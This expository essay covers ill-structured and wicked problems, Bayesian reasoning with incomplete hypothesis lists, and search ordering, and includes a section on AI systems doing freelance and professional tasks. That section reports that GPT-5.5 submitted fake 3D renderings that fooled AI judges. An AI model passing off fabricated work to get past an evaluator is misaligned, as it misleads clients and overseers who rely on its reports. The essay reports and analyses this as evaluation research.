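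Simon's robot acts as if its model were right, compares the result with the prediction and corrects the difference, so it does not need to know the probability that the box will stop short. A robot that used Bayes' theorem would need a list of what might happen to the box and a probability for each possibility. Simon's robot can respond to a result that nobody listed, which is useful when the possibilities are unknown.

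In exchange, it must be able to notice and correct its errors. If the push sends the box down a staircase, it is too late to correct the error, and a robot with no estimate of the risk had no reason to push more gently. The architect has the same problem with a roof, because leaks appear only after it is built.

Feedback may also lead to the wrong correction. Simon observed that a solver fits new information into the categories it already has, so it tends to keep its existing formulation of the problem. A robot with no category for carpet might decide that the box is heavy. Its next push would probably work better, but its model would be wrong about every other box in the room.

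### Forgotten constraints and the order of work

A solver that works on one part at a time can spoil a part it has already finished. Suppose the architect chooses the furnace and later replaces 200 square feet of wall with glass, which loses 1.1 BTU per hour per square foot per degree instead of 0.1. At a temperature difference of 75 degrees, the heat loss doubles, rising by 200 × 1 × 75 = 15,000 BTU per hour, and the furnace is too small. The architect won't notice the mistake unless something about the windows reminds them of the furnace.

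Simon described several faults of this kind. The finished design may pass every test the architect remembers at the end and still violate a requirement it met earlier. The architect may never think of some requirements. The result also depends on the order of the work, and the procedure provides no way to tell which order is better. An architect who starts with the facade will design a different house from one who starts with the rooms.

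Training reduces these risks for architects, who learn to divide a house into parts that affect one another as little as possible, and to settle matters such as style early so that they constrain everything that follows. In the navy, the departments met once the drawings were nearly complete and they could see where their requirements clashed. They then agreed on the compromises that would harm the ship least. These remedies work only for clashes that somebody expects or notices, so they do not guarantee a consistent design. Simon thought that every design process this complex has unwanted side effects.

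### Wicked problems

In the same year, two Berkeley professors, Rittel and Webber (1973), argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* that public policy involves a different kind of problem. They called these problems "wicked", meaning tricky or malignant, and contrasted them with "tame" ones such as solving an equation or finding a checkmate in five moves. With a tame problem, the task is clear, and so is whether someone has completed it.

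They gave ten properties of wicked problems, beginning with the lack of a definitive formulation. Poverty, for example, may mean low income, but low income may come from a weak economy or a lack of skills. The problem includes the schools if a lack of skills is the cause, and the health services if poor health is. Each diagnosis points to a remedy, so a planner cannot finish describing the problem before starting to solve it. Every wicked problem is also a symptom of another problem, and the choice of explanation determines the kind of solution people look for.

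The solver also has no complete list of options. A city trying to reduce street crime might disarm the police, repeal some laws or give would-be thieves free goods, and nobody can show that there are no other options. Past cases offer limited guidance, because each problem may differ from earlier ones in some decisive way. A city planning a subway may resemble San Francisco in most respects but have commuters with quite different habits.

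The remaining properties concern the test. Solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and the people who judge them have different interests and values. Planning has no natural end point. The effects of a decision continue for years, so no test is final, and a planner who builds a freeway to see how it works cannot easily undo it. Scientists may propose hypotheses that turn out to be false, but planners are responsible for what their mistakes do to people.

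The house shares some of these properties, including the missing list and the missing test. Rittel and Webber also recommended something close to Simon's alternation, a process of argument in which an image of the problem and of the solution emerges gradually. They differ most from Simon on feedback. In their example, a city hires more police to reduce crime, and in the following years both arrests and offenses rise. Supporters of the policy can say that crime would have risen even more without the extra officers, or that it is too early to tell. Unlike the robot, which can look at the box again and try another push, the city cannot find out what would have happened with fewer police.

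This is a serious limit on Simon's account, which assumes that a solver will learn from the outside world where its model is wrong. It is less certain whether policy problems are different in kind, because Rittel and Webber argued from examples and collected no data. Two cities may differ, so comparisons between them need care, but that does not make earlier cases useless. Rittel and Webber also classed chess as tame because they were thinking of a set puzzle with a known goal, whereas Simon was considering a whole game against an opponent.

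### Designers and puzzle solvers compared

If Simon was right that both kinds of problem need the same processes, people working on them should think in similar ways. Goel (1992) tested this in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, using recordings of people thinking aloud. He examined sixteen recordings and reported results for three designers and two puzzle solvers. An architect designed an automated post office for the Berkeley campus, a mechanical engineer designed a postal machine to go in it, and an instructional designer planned a course on a computer system. The designers were all experienced professionals and worked for two to three hours, with the experimenter playing the client.

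The puzzle solvers were undergraduates whose recordings Newell and Simon had published in 1972. They had to replace each letter in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT with a digit to make the sum correct, given that D is 5. One deduction leads to another. For example, D + D is 10, so T must be 0 and a 1 carries into the next column.

Goel divided the recordings into short statements, each expressing one thought. Explicit deduction produced 41% of the puzzle solvers' statements, but only 1.3% of the designers'. The designers mostly adapted things they remembered. The architect divided the post office into 34 parts and made about 83 of the 1,122 possible links between them, or 7.4%. One puzzle solver worked with six columns and made 6 of the 30 possible links between them, or 20%.

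The designers also returned to unfinished parts with ideas they had gained elsewhere, and built a solution gradually. The puzzle solvers learned little from a failed attempt except that it had failed. Designers sometimes tried to change the client's requirements to suit a solution they already knew, which is the same strategy as in Reitman's silk purse example. Puzzle solvers could not do this without abandoning the puzzle they had been given.

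The comparison covers only five people, and the two groups differed in age, training and task length as well as in the kind of problem. The count of links is also ambiguous, because Goel counted the connections the architect considered, not the ones that would have mattered in the finished building. An architect can ignore most connections between the parts of a post office, which makes a large design manageable. A low count may reflect good judgment or an oversight, such as one that leaves a house with too small a furnace.

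Goel also conceded that the two groups are hard to tell apart at the level of states and operators, and that the differences appear only in a more abstract description. This supports Simon's claim about basic processes. It also suggests that the claim leaves out much of what distinguishes design, since a reader could not predict from a list of basic steps that designers renegotiate the task or keep improving a partial solution.

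### Does the recognition process explain anything?

Dorst (2006), in *Design Problems and Design Paradoxes*, went further and questioned the logic of Simon's argument. Simon had argued that the same processes could solve both kinds of problem because no sharp boundary separates them. Dorst objected that two things can differ even if nobody can say where one ends and the other begins. He also called the argument circular, because Simon described both kinds of problem in the same terms from the start.

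His second objection concerns the recognition process. Turning a vague task into a definite one is most of the work, and Simon assigned it to a "noticing and evoking" mechanism that he did not specify. Two architects with different memories will notice different things, and each new interpretation builds on earlier ones. Dorst therefore concludes that the solver does not start with a single problem. He and Nigel Cross had studied designers at work and found that the designers developed the problem and the solution together until the two fitted each other.

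Dorst took an example from the management researcher Armand Hatchuel. A group of friends who want to see a good film can choose from what is on in town. If they want to have a party, they have to decide what sort of party it will be, find out what they need to learn, and work out how to agree. Dorst concluded that design involves more than problem solving. He proposed describing it as resolving a paradox, such as the need for a product to be present when someone uses it and take up no space at other times.

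The objection about the recognition process is strong, and Simon partly conceded the point when he remarked on the lack of experience with large memories. The objection about interpretation is weaker. Simon said at the outset that structure depends on the solver as well as the problem, and different memories would lead to different houses in his account too. Dorst called his own alternative a fledgling theory, and it doesn't specify the missing step either, because it gives no procedure for resolving a paradox.

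In *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, Reed (2015) judged Simon more favorably. Reed, a psychologist who had worked with Simon for six months in 1975 on a river-crossing puzzle, wrote the review to see whether ideas from such puzzles apply to design. In one experiment, people needed an average of 30 moves to get five missionaries and five cannibals across the river, but only 20 when the experimenters gave them a useful intermediate goal. Reed compared such goals with the parts into which designers divide their work.

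He also cited a study of three programmers who designed software for indexing a book. The one who knew most about the task recalled most of the design, while one who knew less had to go back and correct mistakes. This fits Simon's account, in which recognition reduces the need for search. But a solver that finds its alternatives by recognition will tend to find familiar ones. When experimenters showed people examples before asking them to invent a toy, the inventions resembled the examples, even when the instructions were to avoid this.

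Reed concluded that the same principles apply to all problems, but in different ways as the problems become less structured. He accepted Goel's finding that designers return to earlier parts of their work, and he left open whether wicked problems are harder still. Reed, a former collaborator of Simon's, was reviewing other people's studies, and his review shows that Simon's concepts are useful for describing design. Dorst's question about how a solver knows what to retrieve remained unanswered.

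Language models can now perform the missing step. A model asked to design a heating system for a cold climate can list relevant requirements even though nobody has written a rule for retrieving each one. This supports Simon's view that a program can build up a problem from a large store of knowledge. However, the model may miss important requirements or stop following some of them as the work goes on.

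### AI on work without an exact test

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 240 freelance projects of this kind, in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. Half had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. Each system received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. Three evaluators judged each result by majority vote, and they agreed about 94% of the time.

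The team first tried rubrics, which are lists of specific requirements with a score for each. These were often not enough, especially in design, because work could meet the requirements and still fall below professional standards. The evaluators therefore judged each piece of work as a whole.

In October 2025 the best system, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the results and missing or incomplete work in 36%. Some faults match those Simon described in architects. A house looked different in different 3D views, which is a clash between parts of a design. Floor plans did not follow the client's sketches, so the systems had lost a constraint they were given at the start.

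Results improved quickly. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on an update from the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could complete 16.1% of these projects to a professional standard by July 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Fable 5 did this without an exact test to guide it.

Part of the improvement up to July came from a new way of organizing the work. After one agent finished a project, a second acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back with complaints until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. Like the navy's meetings, this gives the solver another chance to notice a forgotten requirement. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for other models, so its lead is not due to the model alone.

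The index leaves out part of what makes a problem poorly defined. The professional who had done each job supplied its brief, and the team checked that the brief had enough information to complete the work. The team also excluded projects that required talking to the client. Simon's architect learns some of the requirements from conversations with the client, and Goel's designers used such conversations to renegotiate the task.

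Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also tested AI models as judges. The AI judges ranked the systems in roughly the right order but greatly overestimated how often the newer ones succeeded. Their estimates were nearly three times too high for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times too high for Claude Opus 4.8. 新智元 reports that in one project GPT-5.5 submitted fake renderings of a 3D model. Only someone who opened the model and inspected its geometry could see that the pictures did not come from it. A solver can exploit any judge that checks only the pictures, and a thorough check requires many of the same skills as the work itself. An AI critic can still be useful during the work, because each real fault it finds is worth fixing even if it misses others, but a judge deciding whether to accept the work must catch every serious fault.

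Rubrics have a similar weakness. Epoch AI, a research organization, used them to score AI systems on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including newer versions of those two, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Work can earn a high partial score and still be unusable, because one serious fault may outweigh many requirements met. Even a full score covers only the requirements the rubric's author thought to include, just as Simon's architect can test a design only against requirements that have come to mind.

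## What probability needs before it can start: a list of possibilities

A Bayesian calculation divides a fixed total of belief, 100%, among the hypotheses somebody thought to list. Bayes' theorem uses new evidence to move belief from one listed hypothesis to another, but no step in the calculation adds a hypothesis.

Suppose a doctor thinks that an illness has either cause A or cause B, and gives each a prior of 50%. A certain blood test comes back abnormal 2% of the time if the cause is A and 0.1% of the time if it is B. Once the cause is known, one result makes another no more or less likely. The patient has two tests, and both are abnormal. The probability of this is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 under A and 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001 under B. (Statisticians call the probability of the evidence under a hypothesis the likelihood of that hypothesis.) Since the priors are equal, the posterior of A is:

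0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.000001) ≈ 0.9975

The doctor is now about 99.75% sure of A, although only one patient in 2,500 with cause A would have these results. A is favored because the results are even less likely under B. Suppose the true cause is C, a disease the doctor has not thought of, which makes the test abnormal half the time. If the doctor had listed C with a prior of just 1% and split the rest equally between A and B, the same two tests would have put C at about 93% and A at about 7%. With only A and B on the list, more abnormal results make the doctor more confident in the wrong cause. A third raises A to 99.99%.

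Leaving C off the list has the same effect as giving it a prior of zero. Bayes' theorem multiplies each prior by a likelihood, so no data can raise C's probability above zero. Missing numbers are a different problem, because the doctor can estimate them and correct the estimates as data arrive.

### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage wrote the axioms that people usually cite in support of subjective probability. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), first published in 1954, sets out a decision as a table. In one example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The table has a row for each act, a column for each state of the egg, and a consequence in each cell. If the cook is also unsure whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelet, the table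 needs four states instead of two. Splitting the states this way can cover any doubt the cook has, but not a possibility that has never occurred to the cook, although Savage thought it would always work.

Savage contrasted two proverbs. The first, "Look before you leap", carried to its extreme, requires a person to consider every possible state of the world and choose a single policy for the rest of their life. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because nobody could do it, even to plan a picnic or play chess. He took the second, "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", to mean picking out a problem small enough to look before leaping within it, which he called a small world. He could not give criteria for choosing one, and thought the choice might be a matter of judgment and experience.

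In Savage's technical definition, a small world sorts the states of the whole world into groups. Every state belongs to a group, so the list is complete even though it lacks detail. "Rotten", for instance, covers every way an egg can be rotten. The doctor's list of A and B does not qualify, because C belongs to neither. "A" and "not A" would qualify, but then the doctor needs the probability of two abnormal tests given "not A", and "not A" includes causes nobody has thought of.

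Coarse groups can also distort probabilities even when the list of possibilities is complete. Savage worked out a person's probabilities from the bets they prefer, but a prize may be worth more in some states than in others. Suppose Jones, a car buyer in one of Savage's examples, thinks a sunny summer and a wet one are equally likely, but would get twice as much value from a convertible in a sunny one. Jones would rather bet on sun than on rain if the prize is the convertible. Someone who treated the car's value as fixed would conclude that Jones puts the probability of sun at two thirds. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled in this way, but he found no practical criterion for ruling it out.

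In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), the economist Binmore writes that modern Bayesians have ignored Savage's restriction, and that Savage called it "preposterous" to apply the theory outside a small world. In his own book, Savage used the word to describe the "Look before you leap" principle when carried to extremes, but he still defended the principle as the proper subject of the discussion.

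Binmore's main argument does not depend on the quotation. Savage's axioms require only that a person's choices be consistent. In Binmore's account, people make them consistent by imagining everything they might learn, asking what they would then believe, and revising their gut feelings until these judgments agree. They cannot do this if they cannot guess what they might learn. After an event they did not foresee, they may have good reason to rethink their beliefs from scratch instead of applying Bayes' rule to the old ones.

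Binmore has no objection to Bayesian statistics where similar priors have worked before, or to Bayesian methods in game theory, since a game is a small world almost by definition. Yet chess was one of Savage's examples of a problem too big for the principle. The rules of chess determine every possible position, so the list is complete, but it is too long for anyone to work through. A faster computer would help with chess but not with the doctor's list, which is short and is missing C.

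### The catch-all hypothesis

An obvious repair is to add "something else" to the list. The statistician G.A. Barnard discussed this with Savage in an exchange published in 1962, which a statistics blog reprinted as Barnard (2015), *The “catch-all” factor*. Barnard argued that nobody can list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data. Savage answered that a person can always complete the list with a catch-all hypothesis, which is true if none of the others is. He admitted that the probability of the data given "something else" would be vague, but he thought the method workable as long as a person could honestly regard "something else" as rather improbable.

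Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Nobody can say, because only a definite hypothesis gives the data a probability. Suppose the doctor gives the catch-all a prior of 1%. The probability of A would end up at about 2% if "something else" made two abnormal tests certain, but would stay at 99.75% if it made them impossible. The doctor has no basis for choosing how likely the tests are between these extremes, so the probability of A could be almost anything.

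Savage's condition is therefore not enough, because a small prior for the catch-all is safe only if some listed hypothesis also makes the data reasonably likely. If A made each test abnormal half the time, A's posterior would be at least 92% whatever figure the doctor chose for the catch-all.

In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, the philosopher Wesley Salmon explains why the missing figure is so hard to estimate. The catch-all combines every hypothesis that nobody is taking seriously, including discoveries scientists have yet to make. Salmon argues that estimating its likelihood would mean guessing the future history of science.

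Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian in the 1962 discussion, was content to leave the figure out. He said that a posterior holds on the condition that there is nothing new, and that if somebody proposes a brilliant new hypothesis tomorrow, "of course we bring it in". Barnard replied that such posteriors are not comparable, because two experimenters may each give a probability of one third to the hypothesis that their penny is fair after considering different alternatives. Lindley would have bet at 2 to 1 in both cases. Barnard thought this made sense only for someone who knew that there was nothing new.

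Salmon preferred to compare two hypotheses directly. The ratio of their posteriors is the ratio of their priors multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods, so the catch-all is not needed. For the doctor, A is 0.0004/0.000001 = 400 times as probable as B, whatever other explanations there are. Salmon considered this comparison sufficient for science because, as the historian Thomas Kuhn had argued, scientists choose between rival theories rather than judging one in isolation. It is not always sufficient for choosing an action. If a drug cures A and harms everyone else, its expected utility depends on the probability of A, which the ratio does not give.

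### Checking the list against the data

A Bayesian can also look for signs that the list is wrong. In *New theory about old evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) give the example of a food inspector who wants to know whether a kitchen takes precautions against Salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a kitchen that takes precautions and 20% in one that does not, and that her test strips are perfect. She orders five dishes, and all five test positive.

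The probability of five positives is 0.01^5, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen, and 0.2^5, or 0.00032, for a careless one. If the inspector began with equal priors, she should now think a careless kitchen more than three million times as probable as a careful one. But even a careless kitchen would produce five positives only about once in 3,000 visits, so she considers whether the strips themselves may be contaminated, which would make every test positive.

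A low probability is not enough to show that something is wrong. Any particular sequence of twenty tosses of a fair coin has a probability of less than one in a million, even if it looks ordinary. To make a useful check, someone has to choose a feature of the data, such as the number of heads, work out how often the hypothesis would produce a value that extreme, and decide how extreme is too extreme.

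Such a check can miss a gap in the list. If an unlisted disease produces the same results as A, those results will not look surprising, even if the disease needs a different treatment. When the check does find a result surprising, it does not supply a new hypothesis. The inspector has to think of the strips herself, and Wenmackers and Romeijn leave the decision to add a hypothesis outside their formal model.

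### Treating what is missing as noise

Robots face a milder version of the problem, because any model of a room leaves out things that affect what happens in it. Bessière, Ahuactzin and colleagues (2003), in *Survey*, propose turning this incompleteness into uncertainty. A programmer specifies the relevant variables and the general form of the probability distributions, but leaves some of the numbers in them for the robot to learn from experience. The robot then uses the resulting probabilities to make decisions. If hidden factors have a large effect, the data vary more and the robot learns a wider distribution.

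Simon's robot, which pushes a box and corrects its model when the box stops short, could learn in this way. Suppose half its pushes are on bare floor, where the box moves one meter, and half on carpet, where it moves 60 centimeters. The robot can learn that each distance has a probability of 50% without a concept of carpet. It can then plan for both distances, which Simon's version could not do.

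The programmer still has to list the possibilities, though. Bessière and colleagues define a variable as a set of mutually exclusive possibilities, one of which must be true. If the variable is the distance the box moves across the floor, the robot cannot record that the box fell down the stairs. The learned probabilities also depend on the hidden factors staying much the same. In a house with carpet everywhere, the robot will predict that half its pushes will go too far until it has collected new data. Learning from data therefore works well for unlisted influences on a listed outcome, but it does not help with an outcome or an explanation that nobody has listed.

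### Adding a possibility later

When someone discovers a new possibility, they need a rule for revising their probabilities to include it. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a theory of how beliefs and choices should change as a person becomes aware of new actions, new consequences, or new links between the two. Their rule keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. In the doctor's case, A is 400 times as probable as B before the discovery of C and must remain so afterwards.

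The rule does not determine how much belief C should get. It allows C to get 20%, which lowers A to about 79.8% and B to 0.2%, but it also allows C to get 90%, which lowers A to about 10% and B to 0.025%. *Operationalizing Reverse Bayesianism* (2020) calls this a key limitation and adds an assumption that narrows the result.

The theory also predicts little about what people will do. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, a comment on the original article, Chambers and Hayashi (2018) proved that the theory allows a person's preferences between available actions to reverse arbitrarily after the discovery of a new consequence. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the theory to cover discoveries that something a person thought possible is impossible.

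Wenmackers and Romeijn also preserve the old ratios, and explain how old evidence can support a new hypothesis. They take a prior for the new hypothesis out of the catch-all, as if it had been on the list from the start, and then apply the evidence. If the inspector gives the careful kitchen, the careless kitchen and the contaminated strips equal priors, the five positive tests raise the probability of contaminated strips to about 99.97%. With a prior of only 1% for contaminated strips, the result is still about 98%. These figures hold only if one of the three hypotheses is true, since the rest of the catch-all has no assigned probability.

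This procedure can go badly wrong with a hypothesis made to fit the data. In a comment on Barnard's exchange with Savage, Michael Lew imagined ten coin tosses and an evil demon that had fixed each one to come out as it did. The demon hypothesis gives the sequence a probability of 1, whereas a fair coin gives it 1/1,024. If both hypotheses have a prior of 50%, the demon hypothesis ends up with a posterior probability of 99.9%. Lew would give it a prior of zero.

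A less drastic answer is to ask what prior the hypothesis would have had before the tosses. There would have been 1,024 demon hypotheses, one for each possible sequence. If they had shared a prior of 50%, each would have started at about 0.05%, and the one that fitted would have ended at 50%, so the tosses would not have supported the idea of a demon. But someone who thinks of a hypothesis only after seeing the data has to reconstruct its prior, and may set it too high if the idea seems good.

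### A prior over every computable hypothesis

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to start with a list of every hypothesis whose predictions a computer could in principle work out. Each hypothesis is a program that generates observations, and shorter programs get more weight. A program n bits long gets a weight of roughly 2^−n, so a 10-bit program gets about 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a thousandth of that. The doctor's cause C would be on this list if any program could describe it.

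Nobody can calculate this prior exactly, because that would require knowing which programs produce the observations. Some programs run for a very long time or forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. A practical version has to limit the length and running time of the programs it considers. The right hypothesis may exceed those limits and so be missing from the list of possibilities, which was the original problem.

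### Is the ideal useful to a limited reasoner?

Some people nevertheless treat Solomonoff's method as the ideal that all good reasoning approximates. The AI researcher Richard Ngo criticized this view, known as strong Bayesianism, in *Against strong bayesianism* (2020). Ngo objected to the idea that a perfect Bayesian is a good guide to how people or AI systems with limited computing power think. The criticism did not extend to Bayesian statistics.

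Ngo compared the perfect Bayesian to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that consists of an enormous lookup table. If the table contained the best action for every possible sequence of inputs over the next million years, Blockhead would act perfectly, but studying it would reveal nothing about reasoning, because it does none. In Ngo's view, a perfect Bayesian simulates every possible universe, which is not thinking either.

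Ngo added a dialogue in which Alice tries to imitate the ideal. She proposes to consider every far-fetched hypothesis, calculate her probabilities to many decimal places, and stop testing her ideas with predictions. Each time, her Bayesian friend Bob tells her to be sensible, but the ideal doesn't specify which of its features she should copy.

One reader of Ngo's post replied that nobody can build a Carnot engine, the most efficient heat engine that physics allows, but a good engine designer still knows about it. Another pointed out that science has many useful limits, such as thermodynamics, which describes infinitely many particles but works well for a finite number. Ngo answered that it is hard to know in advance which idealizations will be useful, and that people can easily overrate one because they can prove theorems about it. A third reader suggested showing in each new field that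 the idealization works in practice.

That suggestion seems right, and it shows a weakness in the Carnot comparison. An engineer can measure how far an engine's efficiency falls short of the limit, but the doctor who is 99.75% sure of A cannot measure how far that answer is from the ideal one, because the distance depends on a disease that is not on the list.

There was also some practical evidence for the Bayesian ideal. A reader who had worked on a company's spelling and grammar checker recognized that its code combined a prior with evidence. Two numbers in the code differed for no reason that made sense in Bayesian terms. The reader investigated and found that the company had been testing the program partly on its own training data. Fixing this improved the results. The ideal helped find the error, but the program's possible answers were already defined.

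Ngo doubted that such successes proved much, since large neural networks often did better with little theory behind them. A defender of Bayesian methods replied that neural networks need vast amounts of data and fail when a company has only a few thousand examples. This reply is weaker now, because language models can do many new tasks after seeing only a few examples. A Bayesian could say that training gives these models a good prior, though nobody wrote down a list of hypotheses to produce it.

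The exchange most relevant to poorly defined problems was about where hypotheses come from. One reader said that Bayesian probability has no formula for generating new ones. Another replied that an ideal reasoner has every hypothesis from the beginning and so never needs such a formula. Both are right, but people don't start with every hypothesis, so they need a way to find new ones. If the data lie on a curve and a person considers only straight lines, fitting will find the best line but not the curve.

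### When a generator misses the answer

A weak method can also miss the answer because its generator may never produce the right candidate. Suppose a safe with a million combinations also has a hidden switch that must be up. A person who does not know about the switch tries every combination with it down, and the safe stays shut. The person at least knows that the answer was not among the candidates, because each was tested against a fixed standard, whether it opens the safe. Bayes' theorem only compares the hypotheses with one another, so the doctor's probabilities for A and B add up to 100% however badly both fit.

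Weak methods lose this advantage when they lack a definite test. The program that chooses warehouses compares the sites it is given and returns the cheapest set it finds, with no sign that a better site exists elsewhere. A search through infinitely many candidates may give no sign either, because there is always another one to try.

Both approaches therefore need a way to notice that no candidate is good enough, and a source of new ones, such as the recognition process that Simon described. The two approaches can also work together. The doctor could decide in advance to look for other causes whenever every listed cause would produce the results in fewer than one patient in 1,000. After two abnormal tests, the doctor would then go back to the medical literature, because even A produces them in only one patient in 2,500.

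## Choosing what to try next

A solver with a list of options, even an incomplete one, must decide which to try first. Generate-and-test doesn't specify the order, while heuristic search uses a score to set it. A program can treat that score as an option's true value or as evidence of that value, which requires probabilities.

### When the chances and costs are known

In 1975, Herbert Simon and the statistician Joseph Kadane worked out the best order in which to try options when each either succeeds or fails and one success is enough. The solver should try them in decreasing order of p/c, where p is the chance that an option succeeds and c is the cost of trying it.

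Suppose that exactly one of three boxes holds a prize, and that the boxes cost different amounts to open:

| Box | Chance of prize (p) | Cost of opening (c) | p/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

In p/c order, the solver first opens C, at a cost of 1. In the 80% of cases where C is empty, it opens B at a cost of 3, and in the 50% of all cases where both are empty, it opens A at a cost of 10. The expected cost is 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.4. Opening the boxes from most to least likely has an expected cost of 10 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 11.7.

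Geiger and Barnett (1991), in *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches*, prove the rule by swapping neighboring options. If options i and j are next to each other in the order, trying i first saves the cost of j whenever i succeeds, an average saving of p_i × c_j. Trying j first saves an average of p_j × c_i. The first saving is larger exactly when p_i/c_i is larger than p_j/c_j. Any order that breaks the rule therefore contains a neighboring pair that the solver can swap to lower the expected cost.

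Simon and Kadane's example was a search for treasure chests buried at several sites. The digger removes the earth in slices a foot thick, and knows the cost of each slice and the chance that a chest lies just below it. The digger can't reach a slice without first removing everything above it, so always taking the best available slice can be a mistake. Suppose the only slice at one site costs 4 and uncovers a chest 20% of the time. At a second site, the top slice costs 4 and never uncovers anything, but the slice below it costs 1 and uncovers a chest half the time. Starting at the first site has an expected cost of 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 8, while starting at the second has an expected cost of 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.

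Treating the two slices at the second site as one option solves this. The combined option has a chance of 0.5, a cost of 5 and a ratio of 0.1, twice that of the first site. Geiger and Barnett's algorithm does this repeatedly. It finds the slice with the highest ratio, puts it next in the order if it is at the surface, and otherwise joins it to the slice above and recalculates the ratio. *Optimal Strategies for a Class of Constrained Sequential Problems* (Kadane and Simon, 1977) gave a method that allows any restriction on which options must precede others.

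An order fixed in advance is not always best. Geiger and Barnett show that when a digger must remove two surface slices to reach a deep slice beneath them, what the digger learns from the first slice can change which one to dig next.

The ratio has an advantage for poorly defined problems, where new options turn up during the work. Barnett pointed out in 1983 that an option's ratio depends only on its own chance and cost, so the solver can add a new option to the existing order without rescoring the rest. If only one option can succeed, adding a new one lowers the probabilities of the others. But their order stays the same if those probabilities all fall by the same proportion, as Karni and Vierø's rule for newly discovered possibilities requires.

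The rule can also take account of time. *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 2013; first presented in part in 1984) applies it to searches where nobody knows in advance how long a candidate will take to test. The program sets a time limit T, gives each candidate of probability p at most p × T, and doubles T if nothing works. If the correct candidate has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and takes one second to test, the program will find it within a small multiple of 1,000 seconds.

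### When the chances are unknown

A solver that does not know the chances can estimate them by trying each option many times on similar problems. Orponen and Greiner (1990), in *On the Sample Complexity of Finding Good Search Strategies*, calculated how many trials are enough. For n independent options with unknown chances and a total cost of C, the number of trials of each option is:

N = 2 × (nC/ε)² × ln(2n/δ)

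Here ε is the most that the expected cost may exceed the best possible, and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it by more than ε. For three options with a total cost of 14, an ε of 1 and a δ of 5%, the formula gives about 16,900 trials of each option. Because this figure covers the worst case, far fewer trials are often enough.

Orponen and Greiner also found that small errors in the estimated chances have only a small effect on the expected cost. Such errors can completely change which order seems best, but the options they put in the wrong order have similar ratios.

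Large errors in the estimated chances can add more to the average cost. A solver with no information about the chances might treat the three boxes as equally likely to hold the prize and open the cheapest first. With the chances in the table, this happens to be the best order. If A held the prize 90% of the time and B and C 5% each, the same policy would cost 12.85 on average, against 10.25 for the best order. The solver cannot tell which case it faces without some information about the chances.

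In a one-off problem, nobody can try each option thousands of times. Feldman's *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II* used a utility function to guide the search for a plan. The function took account of how reliable a plan was, how complex its steps were and how much the goal was worth. It also applied to deciding how to acquire a model of the world. Someone still has to judge reliability and value, but the method does not require a long series of trials.

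### A score taken at face value

Most search programs score each state with a heuristic and don't use probabilities. A common score for the eight puzzle, the sliding-tile game that Soar's builders used, is the Manhattan distance. It is the total number of squares the tiles must move horizontally and vertically to reach their places, with each tile counted as if the others weren't there. The score is never higher than the true number of moves, and it is often lower because tiles get in one another's way.

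A program called Minimin treats this score as exact. It searches every sequence of moves up to a fixed depth, finds the state at that depth with the lowest score, makes one move toward it, and repeats the search. Chess programs that use minimax, the two-player version, also treat the scores at the edge of their search as exact.

In *Heuristic Search as Evidential Reasoning*, a paper from a 1989 workshop, Hansson and Mayer (2013) disputed the general assumption that searching deeper would make up for errors in the score. People expected the states at the edge of the search to be closer to the goal and their scores to be more accurate. But most sequences of moves do not lead toward the goal, so few of the states at the edge are closer to it than the starting state.

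A deeper search also gives the program more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each score has an independent 10% chance of being far too low. With 20 states at the edge of the search, the chance that at least one score is far too low is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Minimin picks the lowest score, so it tends to pick one of these errors.

### A score read as evidence

Hansson and Mayer's program, the Bayesian Problem Solver (BPS), starts from what they called a probabilistic heuristic estimate, which is a state's score together with P(outcome | score), the probability of each possible true distance to the goal given that score. To estimate these probabilities, someone must first solve a set of puzzles and record the score and true distance of each state. Suppose that of 100 solved states with a score of 10, 20 were 10 moves from the goal, 50 were 14 moves away and 30 were 18 moves away. Minimin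 would treat a new state with this score as 10 moves from the goal, whereas BPS would assign the three distances probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, with an average distance of 14.4 moves.

BPS then uses the fact that the distances of neighboring states from the goal can differ by no more than the distance between those states. In an example from route planning, point A is 17 feet from the goal and B is one foot from A, so B is between 16 and 18 feet from the goal. If C is also one foot from B and is 19 feet from the goal, then B must be exactly 18 feet away. When the distances are uncertain, the same reasoning only changes the probabilities of the possible distances.

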